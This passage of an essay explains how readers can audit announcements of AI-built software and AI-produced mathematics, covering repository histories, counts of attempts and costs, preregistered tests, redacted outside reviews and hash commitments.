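A few weeks later Anthropic published a project that was easier to judge, mainly because its author had already listed most of what an auditor would look for. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was for it to compile the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust.

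Carlini reports that the compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles the game Doom and several large open-source programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. But the code it produces runs more slowly than code from GCC, the established open-source compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

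The project's only declared dependency is Rust's standard library, so someone who stopped at the dependency list would conclude that the compiler needs no outside help. In fact it relied on GCC in three ways:

- To build Linux for x86, it calls GCC for the 16-bit code that starts the machine. Claude's own version of that code came to over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32.
- Claude's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
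- During development, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, so that the agents could work out which of the remaining files their own compiler was getting wrong.

A reader could find the compiler's call to GCC for the 16-bit code by searching the source. GCC's help during development is harder to see because the finished compiler doesn't need it, though the agents might not have managed to compile Linux without it. All 16 agents had been hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's changes. Carlini solved this by writing a test system that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and different agents could look for different faults.

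That was an important intervention, although Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code himself. He also watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks on every change. The title of InfoQ's article, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), is a fair summary.

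Carlini published the source code and invited readers to try it on their own C projects. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, known for his work on the C compiler Clang, reviewed it and was generally impressed. His opinion is good evidence of the code's quality, but he couldn't have learned from the code alone how much Carlini had steered the agents.

The history provides some of that information. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, so readers can see which tasks the agents took on and in what order. The published record of the standing instructions is less complete. Carlini printed the short script that restarted Claude after each session and described the prompt in general terms. A third-party guide, *How Claude Built a C Compiler (with Agent Teams)*, uses labelled reconstructions where he did not publish the exact prompt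 files or scripts.

Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access. Claude therefore could not download another compiler's code during the work, but it could still have recalled some from training.

### One person, one agent, three days

After criticising Cursor, the blogger embedding-shapes built a browser too. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes worked with a single agent for three days and produced about 20,000 lines of Rust with no outside Rust packages. The browser uses the operating system's own tools for drawing text and images, which Willison considered reasonable. When he opened his blog in it, one image was missing but everything else was in the right place.

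By Willison's count, FastRender had about 80 times as much code as the other project. It also aimed to do much more, including running a JavaScript engine, so the two projects are not a controlled comparison. But both could display a simple web page, which is roughly what Willison's tests required, so FastRender's million lines don't show how hard that was. Willison told Imustaskforhelp on Hacker News that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of parallel agents are worthwhile. FastRender had at first seemed to him the first real example of a large number of agents achieving something that nobody could achieve another way.

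The small browser is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone, because the engineer could correct the agent at any point in the three days. Willison credited "one agent driven by a talented engineer". In the forum discussion *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, embedding-shape mentions a requirements file written for the project and a file of standing instructions reused from earlier work. To know how much of the design came from the engineer, a reader would need those files and the later messages as well as the code.

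### What a history can hide

A repository's developers control its history and can squash it, which means combining many commits into one. The engineer behind the receipts program could squash the whole weekend's commits into one called "First version", and Saturday's change to the dates would no longer appear separately. Developers often squash commits just to keep a history readable, so a squashed history is no sign of dishonesty.

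A repository's owners can also rewrite old commits. Git, the software behind most repositories, identifies each commit by a checksum that also covers the previous commit's identifier, so altering an old commit changes the identifiers of all later commits. Anyone who saved a copy beforehand can see the difference, but later readers see only a consistent history. An auditor should therefore download the repository, or at least note the latest commit's identifier, on the day of the announcement.

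The blog post by embedding-shapes is a small example of a published revision history. It lists every revision below the text, with the old and new wording. The blogger first wrote that test runs were failing, then added that some of the failures were errors in the workflow file. Another revision added the link to the tested commits. These changes made the criticism more accurate, so the blogger had no reason to hide them.

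Commit names are even weaker evidence. Git takes a commit's name, email address and date from the computer's settings, which anyone can change. After Lin repaired FastRender's build, a forum user asked whether an agent had fixed it on its own, an agent had fixed it on Lin's instructions, or a person had fixed it. Other users searched the commits for an answer, and one found a commit that involved Cursor's agent. The blogger embedding-shapes noticed that the author names kept switching, and that "Ubuntu" appeared only twice while "root" appeared more than 3,700 times. Because "Ubuntu" is the usual name for someone who logs in to a rented server, the blogger hinted that a person had made those two commits.

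The names on the commits make the suspicion reasonable, but they are weak evidence, because a person can log in and start an agent whose commits then carry that person's name. Another user noted that the odd email addresses probably meant only that nobody had filled in the settings. Lin later wrote that the system had made "the vast majority" of the commits, which leaves room for some human ones, but he did not identify them. His team had also logged every agent message and command with a timestamp. Publishing the logs for those few days could have shown far more reliably than the names whether a person or an agent made the commits.

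Even an honest, complete history omits the instructions unless the developers add them, for example by putting prompts in commit messages. In a later run, Lin's team gave the agents a list of banned libraries. Someone reading only the code would see outside packages disappear and might think the agents had chosen to replace them. The agents wrote the replacements, but people made the decision, at least partly because of the complaints.

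### A million lines without a repository

In February 2026, OpenAI described a project of about the same size without offering the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) recounts how three engineers, later seven, used Codex to build an internal product in five months. They directed the agents through roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes). The repository held about a million lines, none of them typed by people. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

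Outsiders can't carry out any of the five steps on this project. They can check only whether the account is internally consistent. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, which fits Lopopolo's statement that people did not have to review the pull requests and that agents did most of the reviewing. But invented figures could be just as consistent. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, repeats the million lines and describes the result as a real product, but OpenAI is the only source for both claims.

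Lopopolo describes more of the human work than a repository would show. He says engineers chose the priorities, broke large goals into smaller tasks and worked out what was missing whenever an agent got stuck. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. He also warns that the agents' ability to deliver a feature from one prompt depends heavily on how the team had set up this repository, and that others should not expect the same without a similar investment. Nobody could have learned as much about what Lin's team did from FastRender's code alone.

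Publishing this repository would still have left gaps, because the agents often squashed their own changes before merging them, but it would have let readers see how much of the project's initial structure the agents had been given. Lopopolo writes that the project began with no human-written code, and also that "a small set of existing templates" guided Codex when it generated the first files. The templates may have been a few lines of configuration or a carefully designed structure that shaped everything built on top of it. Readers could have checked by comparing the templates with the first commit.

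## Counting attempts, failures and costs

Even a complete repository or transcript covers only one project, so it doesn't show how many others the same company started and dropped. Without that number, a reader can learn very little from a success about how capable the AI is.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if a model solves 2% of the open problems it tries, a company that tries 100 of them has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving at least one.

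If a rival's model solves 90% of such problems and is tried on only one, the company has a 90% chance of having a success to announce. Someone who hears only that an AI has solved an open problem therefore has almost no evidence about which of the two models did it, even though the rival's model is 45 times as likely to solve the next one. If both companies published how many problems they tried and how many they solved, readers could easily tell the models apart.

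### Two kinds of 2%

Two models with the same 2% success rate can solve very different numbers of problems over repeated attempts. Suppose one model always solves the same two problems in a set of a hundred and never solves the other 98. After a hundred passes, it would still have solved only two. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on every pass would also solve about two in a single pass, but after a hundred passes it would have solved about 87 of them at least once.

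Real models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Readers need to know both the number of problems and the number of runs on each to tell where. Companies rarely measure the success rate for a famous result, but OpenAI did so in later tests on the unit-distance conjecture, where its internal model succeeded about half the time when given the most computing power.

### Keeping the best run

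The same arithmetic applies when runs receive a score. If F(x) is the chance that one run scores x or less, the chance that the best of n runs scores x or less is F(x)ⁿ. For example, if a model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a single run averages 50, the best of four averages 80 and the best of nine averages 90, although the model is no better.

Reporting the best of nine runs is reasonable if the author states how many runs there were and a program picked the best one, because a customer can then do the same for nine times the price of a single run. The customer can't repeat the selection if the author picked the run after seeing the official marks.

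### The price of a success

If each of the engineer's six runs on the receipts program cost $30, the working program cost $180, counting the five failed runs. In general, if each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. At $10 an attempt and a 2% success rate, that is $500.

Somebody also has to check the answers, including the wrong ones. If a mathematician's time adds $200 per answer, the cost per success rises from $500 to $10,500. A formal proof can remove most of the checking cost.

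An author can't safely estimate the cost of failures from the cost of successes, because a model stops when it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until its time limit. The best figure is therefore total spending, including failures and checking, divided by the number of successes.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had made advances on ten long-standing problems. The advances included a construction of non-sofic groups, whose existence had been a central open question in group theory, and new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results" but does not state how many problems the company had tried.

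Willison (2026) noticed the omission the same day. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, wrote that "the missing number is the denominator" and reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI had acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon a mathematician's blog that passed on a rumour of about 500 problems tried. If the rumour is true, the success rate would be about 2%, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

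The missing number also makes the cost hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices it charged for its Sol model, or about $200 per solution. Willison mistook the $2,000 for the cost of each solution. If the rumour is right and every attempt cost $200, OpenAI used $100,000 worth of tokens, or $10,000 per solution. Either price would be low for a problem that had been open for decades, but a mathematician with a small grant might be able to afford only the $200. Neither price includes the labour of preparing the manuscripts or the computing for the Lean proofs.

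Harvey also recounts a test by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who said that the public model Claude Fable reproduced roughly half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The number of problems attempted is known, but OpenAI had chosen all ten from those its own model could solve. They are probably easier for AI than most open problems, so Claude's success rate on open problems generally is likely to be well below half. The selection also favours Astra when the two models are compared. A fairer comparison would include problems that Claude had solved first or, better still, use a list that neither company chose.

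### 372 results in October

OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company released 722 papers, organised into 372 results. A reader couldn't tell from these counts alone whether the model had improved or had just worked through more problems.

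This time OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had set the model, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release followed some recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians, which had asked for failure counts. Other mathematicians were protesting about tests on closed models at the time.

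The success rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and claimed to have settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs were provided for 42%.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
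| A problem described as fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Counting papers instead of results would nearly double the top figure. For about 252 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code states the paper's main theorem, which would make the rate 6.3%. That count is higher than the 156 in the table, perhaps partly because OpenAI promised to keep adding files.

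Leech and colleagues call the 9.3% rate "insanely impressive" but note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The two rates are comparable only if the problems were about equally hard and OpenAI counted successes in the same way, so the drop doesn't show that the model got worse. A company that starts with the most promising problems should expect its rate to fall as it moves on to others. If OpenAI added 1,000 problems the model couldn't solve to the 4,000, the same model's rate would fall from 9.3% to 7.4%.

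An outside list would help with this difficulty. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the 500 most important open problems in one ranking. OpenAI did not choose that list, but AI systems made the ranking, and OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems.

#### Mistakes among the successes

OpenAI keeps a public list of changes to the papers. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues, who regard repairs as normal in research mathematics. If each withdrawn proof was the only support for one result, the success rate falls from 9.3% to 9.2%. But by that date mathematicians had only had four days to read 722 papers, so three is a minimum.

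The number of attempts also matters here, because each failure gives reviewers another chance to accept a wrong proof. Suppose that the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems, and that reviewers accepted wrong proofs for 2% of the other 3,700. They would accept 74 wrong proofs along with the 300 right ones, so about one published result in five would be false. If the model had solved 3,000 of the problems, the same reviewers would let through fewer than one false result in every hundred published. Complete Lean proofs largely avoid this problem.

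#### Runs and computing time

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI said a single AI agent had produced almost every result from a single prompt. This rules out large teams of agents for most results, but not repeated runs. A company could give one agent the same prompt ten times, keep the proof that worked and describe it the same way.

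OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, including them multiplies the figures per result by about 11, to 32 hours and $1,100 to $11,000. The average per fully solved problem is then about 51 hours.

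The average also obscures some results that needed far more time. The most celebrated result ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been, weeks before Alpöge proved the full hypothesis. OpenAI states in the repository notes that this result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours.

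OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, about 3% of the total. Leech and colleagues write that the same ten came with prompts, though OpenAI mentions only the summaries in its announcement. The ten may not be typical if OpenAI chose them because they were interesting. They also can't show how the model behaved on the roughly 3,600 problems where it failed.

### Announcing the rules before the test

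A total number of attempts published afterwards still depends on the company's honesty about which attempts to include. Researchers can avoid much of this reliance on trust by choosing the problems, the number of runs and the marking rules before anyone knows the results.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Scientific American reported that the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and that three former medallists had marked its proofs. OpenAI posted the proofs online, so anyone could check the marking. But a participant in a Lean community (2025) discussion noted that it was unclear how much computing the model had used in those hours, and The Decoder reported criticism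 of OpenAI for withholding the costs and much of the method.

That month, Tao would not comment on AI competition results that companies reported themselves unless they had disclosed the methodology before the competition. The timing matters because a company that describes its method only after a success may have tried several methods and can leave out the ones that failed. If every method fails, it can say nothing, and the public will never know it took part. Both omissions are harder for a company that has announced its entry beforehand.

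#### How First Proof did it

The first batch of First Proof, in February 2026, had a fixed denominator of ten problems. The organisers had little control over how people worked and did not grade the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* describes how they tightened every stage for the second batch.

- **Problems.** Mathematicians contributed problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss them with any AI system beforehand, except one that kept none of the data. They also registered a statement of each problem's novelty and difficulty, so nobody could decide that a problem was easy only after an AI had solved it.
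- **Running.** Each system had to use publicly available models, take all ten problems at once and finish within 24 hours with no further human input. The organisers ran the systems themselves on newly rented machines. Teams had to let them publish all the outputs, logs and code, so no team could hide a bad result.
- **Grading.** About 30 experts marked the answers, with two or three referees for each. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. Referees put a proof with a gap in the "minor revisions" category only if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

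Seven problems received at least one passing answer. For two others, at least one system produced a possibly workable approach that needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the last, a problem in metric geometry.

The figure of seven out of ten combines the successes of all four systems, as Jiang and colleagues point out, and is not the success rate of any one of them. It is another case of counting at least one success in several attempts. If the four were equally good and succeeded independently, each would need a success rate of only about 26% to reach seven out of ten, since 1 − 0.74⁴ is about 0.70. Real systems tend to succeed on the same problems, so the best of the four probably did better than 26%.

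The way the organisers chose the problems also affects the rate. They gave candidate problems to several leading models for 30 minutes, and none solved any of the ten used in the test. They dropped two other candidates because AI found that the answer followed quickly from published work. The ten are therefore probably harder for AI than a typical research problem with a short proof. But a mathematician had already solved each of them, which isn't true of open problems.

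First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was one of the four systems. The donations seem a minor worry, because the referees didn't know which system had written an answer and the organisers published the referee reports.

#### When a system declines to answer

The third batch tested five systems on ten new problems, and its results came out on 14 October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. ProofCouncil is a harness that had also taken part in June.

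Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the problems. It solved 30% of all the problems, but 60% of the answers it gave were right. Someone who wants as many theorems as possible would care about the first figure, while a mathematician who has to read every proof might care more about the second. The scoring rule took some account of this by giving zero for an unanswered problem and marks from −1 to 1 for the rest, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof.

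Ten problems are too few for a firm ranking. If the ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of a system that solved seven would run from about 35% to 93%, and a gap of two problems between ProofCouncil and Astra could easily be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues also warn against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

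The paper that lists these scores also reports results from its own harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems, so the number of problems was again fixed. A second language model compared the results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. These grades are weaker evidence than the referees' scores because an answer can match the published one and still have a faulty proof.

#### Open problems on a fixed list

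First Proof needs new problems for each batch, while the research group Epoch AI keeps lists of unsolved problems and tests newly released models on them. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs at every problem on the main list, with a budget of a million tokens per run. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem in one run would solve it at least once in four runs about 59% of the time. Because Epoch AI states the number of runs, readers can take the repeated attempts into account.

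Epoch AI (2026) has also announced 68 problems that had no known solution in August 2026. Models work on these without internet access, using a stored collection of mathematics papers. The list will become less useful as later models learn from published solutions. A company could also practise on a public list, then announce only the model that did best. First Proof prevents this by holding back its problems until the test.

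### One famous problem

Some people reply that the number of problems an AI attempted hardly matters if it solves a famous enough one. They say that settling a question mathematicians couldn't answer for eighty years is remarkable, even if the AI failed on a thousand others.

A researcher who tests a hundred useless drugs will find a few that seem to work by chance, so the number of tests affects whether to believe the result. But a proof that passes a reliable check is correct no matter how many attempts came before it. It can also be valuable immediately. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of the unit-distance disproof, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems.

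The reply therefore supports the claim about the artefact and one modest capability claim, that an AI system has made a major contribution at least once. Epoch AI makes the same limited claim when it calls such results an "existence proof". This was worth establishing in May 2026, when people could still reasonably doubt it. One success on a hard problem also refutes the claim that AI can never do such work, however many other attempts fail.

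But the reply doesn't support a claim about how often the AI succeeds, what a success costs or which company's model is better. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is an example. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company tried its new model on several of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, and used roughly 10,000 agents. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the millions of dollars. The proof is an achievement whatever it cost, but few mathematicians have a budget like that. Someone with one open problem and a few hundred dollars would learn more from the 9.3% success rate in October, if their problem resembled the 4,000 that OpenAI tried.

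## When the record cannot be made public

The company behind the receipts program could easily publish its six runs and their cost. The forty sample photographs would be harder to publish because some of them show customers' names and the last digits of their bank cards. Authors who withhold part of a record often have a good reason like this, but it seldom applies to the whole record.

### What each reason covers

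| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the author can still publish | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrets | Harness, standing instructions, training methods | Model version, number of runs, interventions, cost | When rivals have caught up |
| Traces that rivals could train on | Full reasoning traces | Everything people typed, most tool calls, short extracts | When the model is out of date |
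| Personal data | Names, private messages, photographs | Almost everything else, with each cut marked | Often never |
| Unfixed security flaws | Where the flaw is and how to exploit it | Number of flaws, dates of reports, false alarms | When users have installed the fix |
| Findings that could speed up dangerous work | The method, and sometimes the result | Perhaps only that the finding exists and who has checked it | Hard to predict |

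Commercial secrecy is the easiest of these reasons to overuse. One test is whether a competitor could use the missing item. A competitor could use a harness, but knowing the number of runs would not help it build anything, though the number might put off a customer. Jiang and colleagues sort the evidence for a mathematical claim into six kinds, and they treat disclosure of workflow and resources separately from the human contribution. A company with a secret harness has to leave gaps in its account of the workflow, but it can still list every correction a person typed.

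Companies keep reasoning traces private because a rival can train its own model to imitate them, a technique called *distillation*. A rival would normally want a large and varied collection, so the objection to publishing one trace is much weaker than the objection to publishing thousands. A single trace of a famous proof would probably teach another model very little, though engineers might learn something from reading it. These concerns don't justify withholding the human side of the conversation.

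An author can usually remove personal data and publish the rest. The company could replace each name in the transcript with a label such as "Customer A", so that readers can still follow what happened to one person's receipts. The photographs are harder to replace, because if the company uses invented receipts instead, others can run the prompt but cannot repeat the same test.

An unfixed security flaw needs to stay secret only temporarily, so the author should say when the secrecy will end, such as thirty days after the fix is released. In the meantime, a public ledger can list each flaw by number, with the date the program's maintainers were told and whether they have confirmed and fixed it. Readers need all of these entries because a long list of reported flaws may include many false alarms and few repairs.

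Findings that could speed up dangerous work are the hardest case, because outsiders cannot judge the danger without seeing the findings. An author who withholds the record for this reason is asking readers to trust both the result and the need for secrecy.

### Fixing a text without showing it

In 1676 Robert Hooke wanted credit for his law of springs before he was ready to explain it, so he printed the letters ceiiinosssttuv. Two years later he rearranged them into *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force".

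A *hash commitment* does the same job more reliably. A hash function turns any text into a short code called a hash, like the checksums in a manifest. The author adds a random string to the text, publishes the hash of the result, and later reveals both the text and the string so that anyone can recalculate the hash.

A pocket calculator is enough to work through a toy version. Suppose the engineer wants to commit to the number of runs, 6, without revealing it yet. The engineer picks four random digits, 4821, and writes them after the 6 to make 64,821. The toy hash function squares this number, divides by 99,991 and keeps the remainder. The square is 4,201,762,041 and the remainder is 40,230, which the engineer posts on Monday. A month later the engineer reveals the 6 and the 4821, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

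Without the random digits, the engineer would have posted 36, and a customer could have found the answer by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. Four digits are too few in practice, because a computer can try every combination in an instant. A random 128-bit string has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to search.

The toy function has a worse fault, which is that different numbers can leave the same remainder. The number 35,170 also leaves the remainder 40,230, so a dishonest engineer could reveal a 3 and the digits 5170 and claim to have needed only three runs. Standard hash functions such as SHA-256 guard against this because nobody knows how to find two texts that give the same code.

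Once the author has opened a commitment, readers know that somebody had exactly this text by the date of the post, provided the author could not alter the date. They don't know who wrote it, because someone who copied a colleague's proof on Friday could post its hash on Saturday and the hash would still match. They also don't know whether the text is true. If the engineer deleted five failed runs from the log before hashing it, the hash will match the shortened log.

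Authors can also mislead readers by making many commitments and choosing which to reveal. A forecaster could post hashes of fifty predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments an author has made, for the same reason they need to know the number of runs.

Each part of a long record should ideally be hashed separately with its own random string. The company could then open the costs in March and the transcript in June. Separate hashes also help with personal data. Covering the names in a transcript means it no longer matches the hash of the original, but if the engineer hashed each message separately, only the edited messages would fail to match.

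### METR reads what the public cannot

A company can also let an outsider read what it will not publish. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.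 METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

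The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public figures are therefore quite uncertain, and METR's choice of "around twice" depends partly on documents that outsiders can't read. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

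METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another equally honest expert with the same documents might have reached a different figure.

METR gave readers some grounds for trusting it. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how the company divided its computing between capabilities and safety. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access in future.

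The best evidence that the access was worth having concerns a different document. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version could not have known that its wording was firmer than the private version's.

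Outside reviews differ in how much the company controls. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, it drafted a summary, which Anthropic could then edit before METR signed off on it. METR explains this in a note at the top, and readers should look for such a note first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers an earlier report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by contrast, METR's reviewers saw the unredacted report and discussed the redactions.

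#### A second reader

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full November report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

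The phrase "accelerate other AI developers" could refer to lost profits or to a more dangerous race, which call for different treatment. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity may justify keeping material out of print but does not prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, which seems reasonable. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and the committee would probably need expert advisers, but sharing the material would allow an independent check on METR's judgement.

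Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that the US Congress should obtain the full version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public part that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Readers who don't know the people who produced the figures might reasonably be slower to accept them than readers who do.

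### Cryptography in July and December

In July 2026 Anthropic could disclose cryptographic weaknesses because they did not affect any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

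The HAWK attack is easy to check without any record of how Claude found it. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and a Lean proof could help people check it, provided experts checked the statement it proves.

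Someone with a full attack on a signature scheme could prove that it works while keeping the code secret. A sceptic would choose a message, and the author would return a forged signature for the sceptic to verify. Like Tartaglia's contest with Fior, this test would show that the author has a working method but not what the method is.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. The post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

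The case for secrecy is strong because people are still using the weak systems and replacing them takes time. The companies' actions are also some evidence that the problem is real. They reported it to the US government and brought their own move to the new standards forward by years, to the first half of 2027. The government is urging everyone to move sooner. But none of this shows how much of the work the AI did. "While testing unreleased models" could mean that a model found a weakness from one prompt or that a cryptographer used a model as an assistant.

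Even a vague announcement gives attackers information. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt told the model to assume that a proof existed, and an attacker can now likewise tell a model, truthfully, that a weakness exists. But saying nothing would have given users less reason to hurry. Vagueness also did harm, since *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

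Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in *Fortune* that week for careful disclosure without slowing the research. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The point is persuasive, but it is also a reason not to keep the methods secret permanently. If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, secrecy only gives people time to replace the weak systems, and there is little reason for it once they have.

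A hash commitment would suit this situation well. Each company could have posted a hash of its findings and dated logs, then published the findings and logs themselves after the move. One of the unaffected NIST standards is built from hash functions, so the new weaknesses probably don't threaten hash commitments. The joint statement includes no hashes, so if the companies later disagree about who found what first, the dated reports they sent to the government may be the best evidence.

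### Labelling the gaps

An author who publishes part of a record should state what is missing and why, who has seen it, and when it will come out. For the receipts program, a short note would be enough:

The company has published every prompt, the correction made on Saturday, the number of runs and their cost. It sells the harness, so it is keeping the harness private. It has covered customers' names in eleven of the forty photographs. It posted a hash of the full transcript on Monday and will release the transcript in June. No outsider has read the transcript yet.

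The author should also mark each cut where it occurs, with its length and the reason. The location matters because a cut just before the program starts working could hide the most important hint in the record, whereas a cut within a customer's address is harmless. METR's table of what it could and could not discuss is a good model for longer reports, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

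The announcement also has to match the published part of the record. Customers can test whether the program works, but until June they can't check that Saturday's correction was the only one. The company should drop the word "alone" from its announcement, or add that readers can't yet check the claim.

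## Showing where the ideas came from

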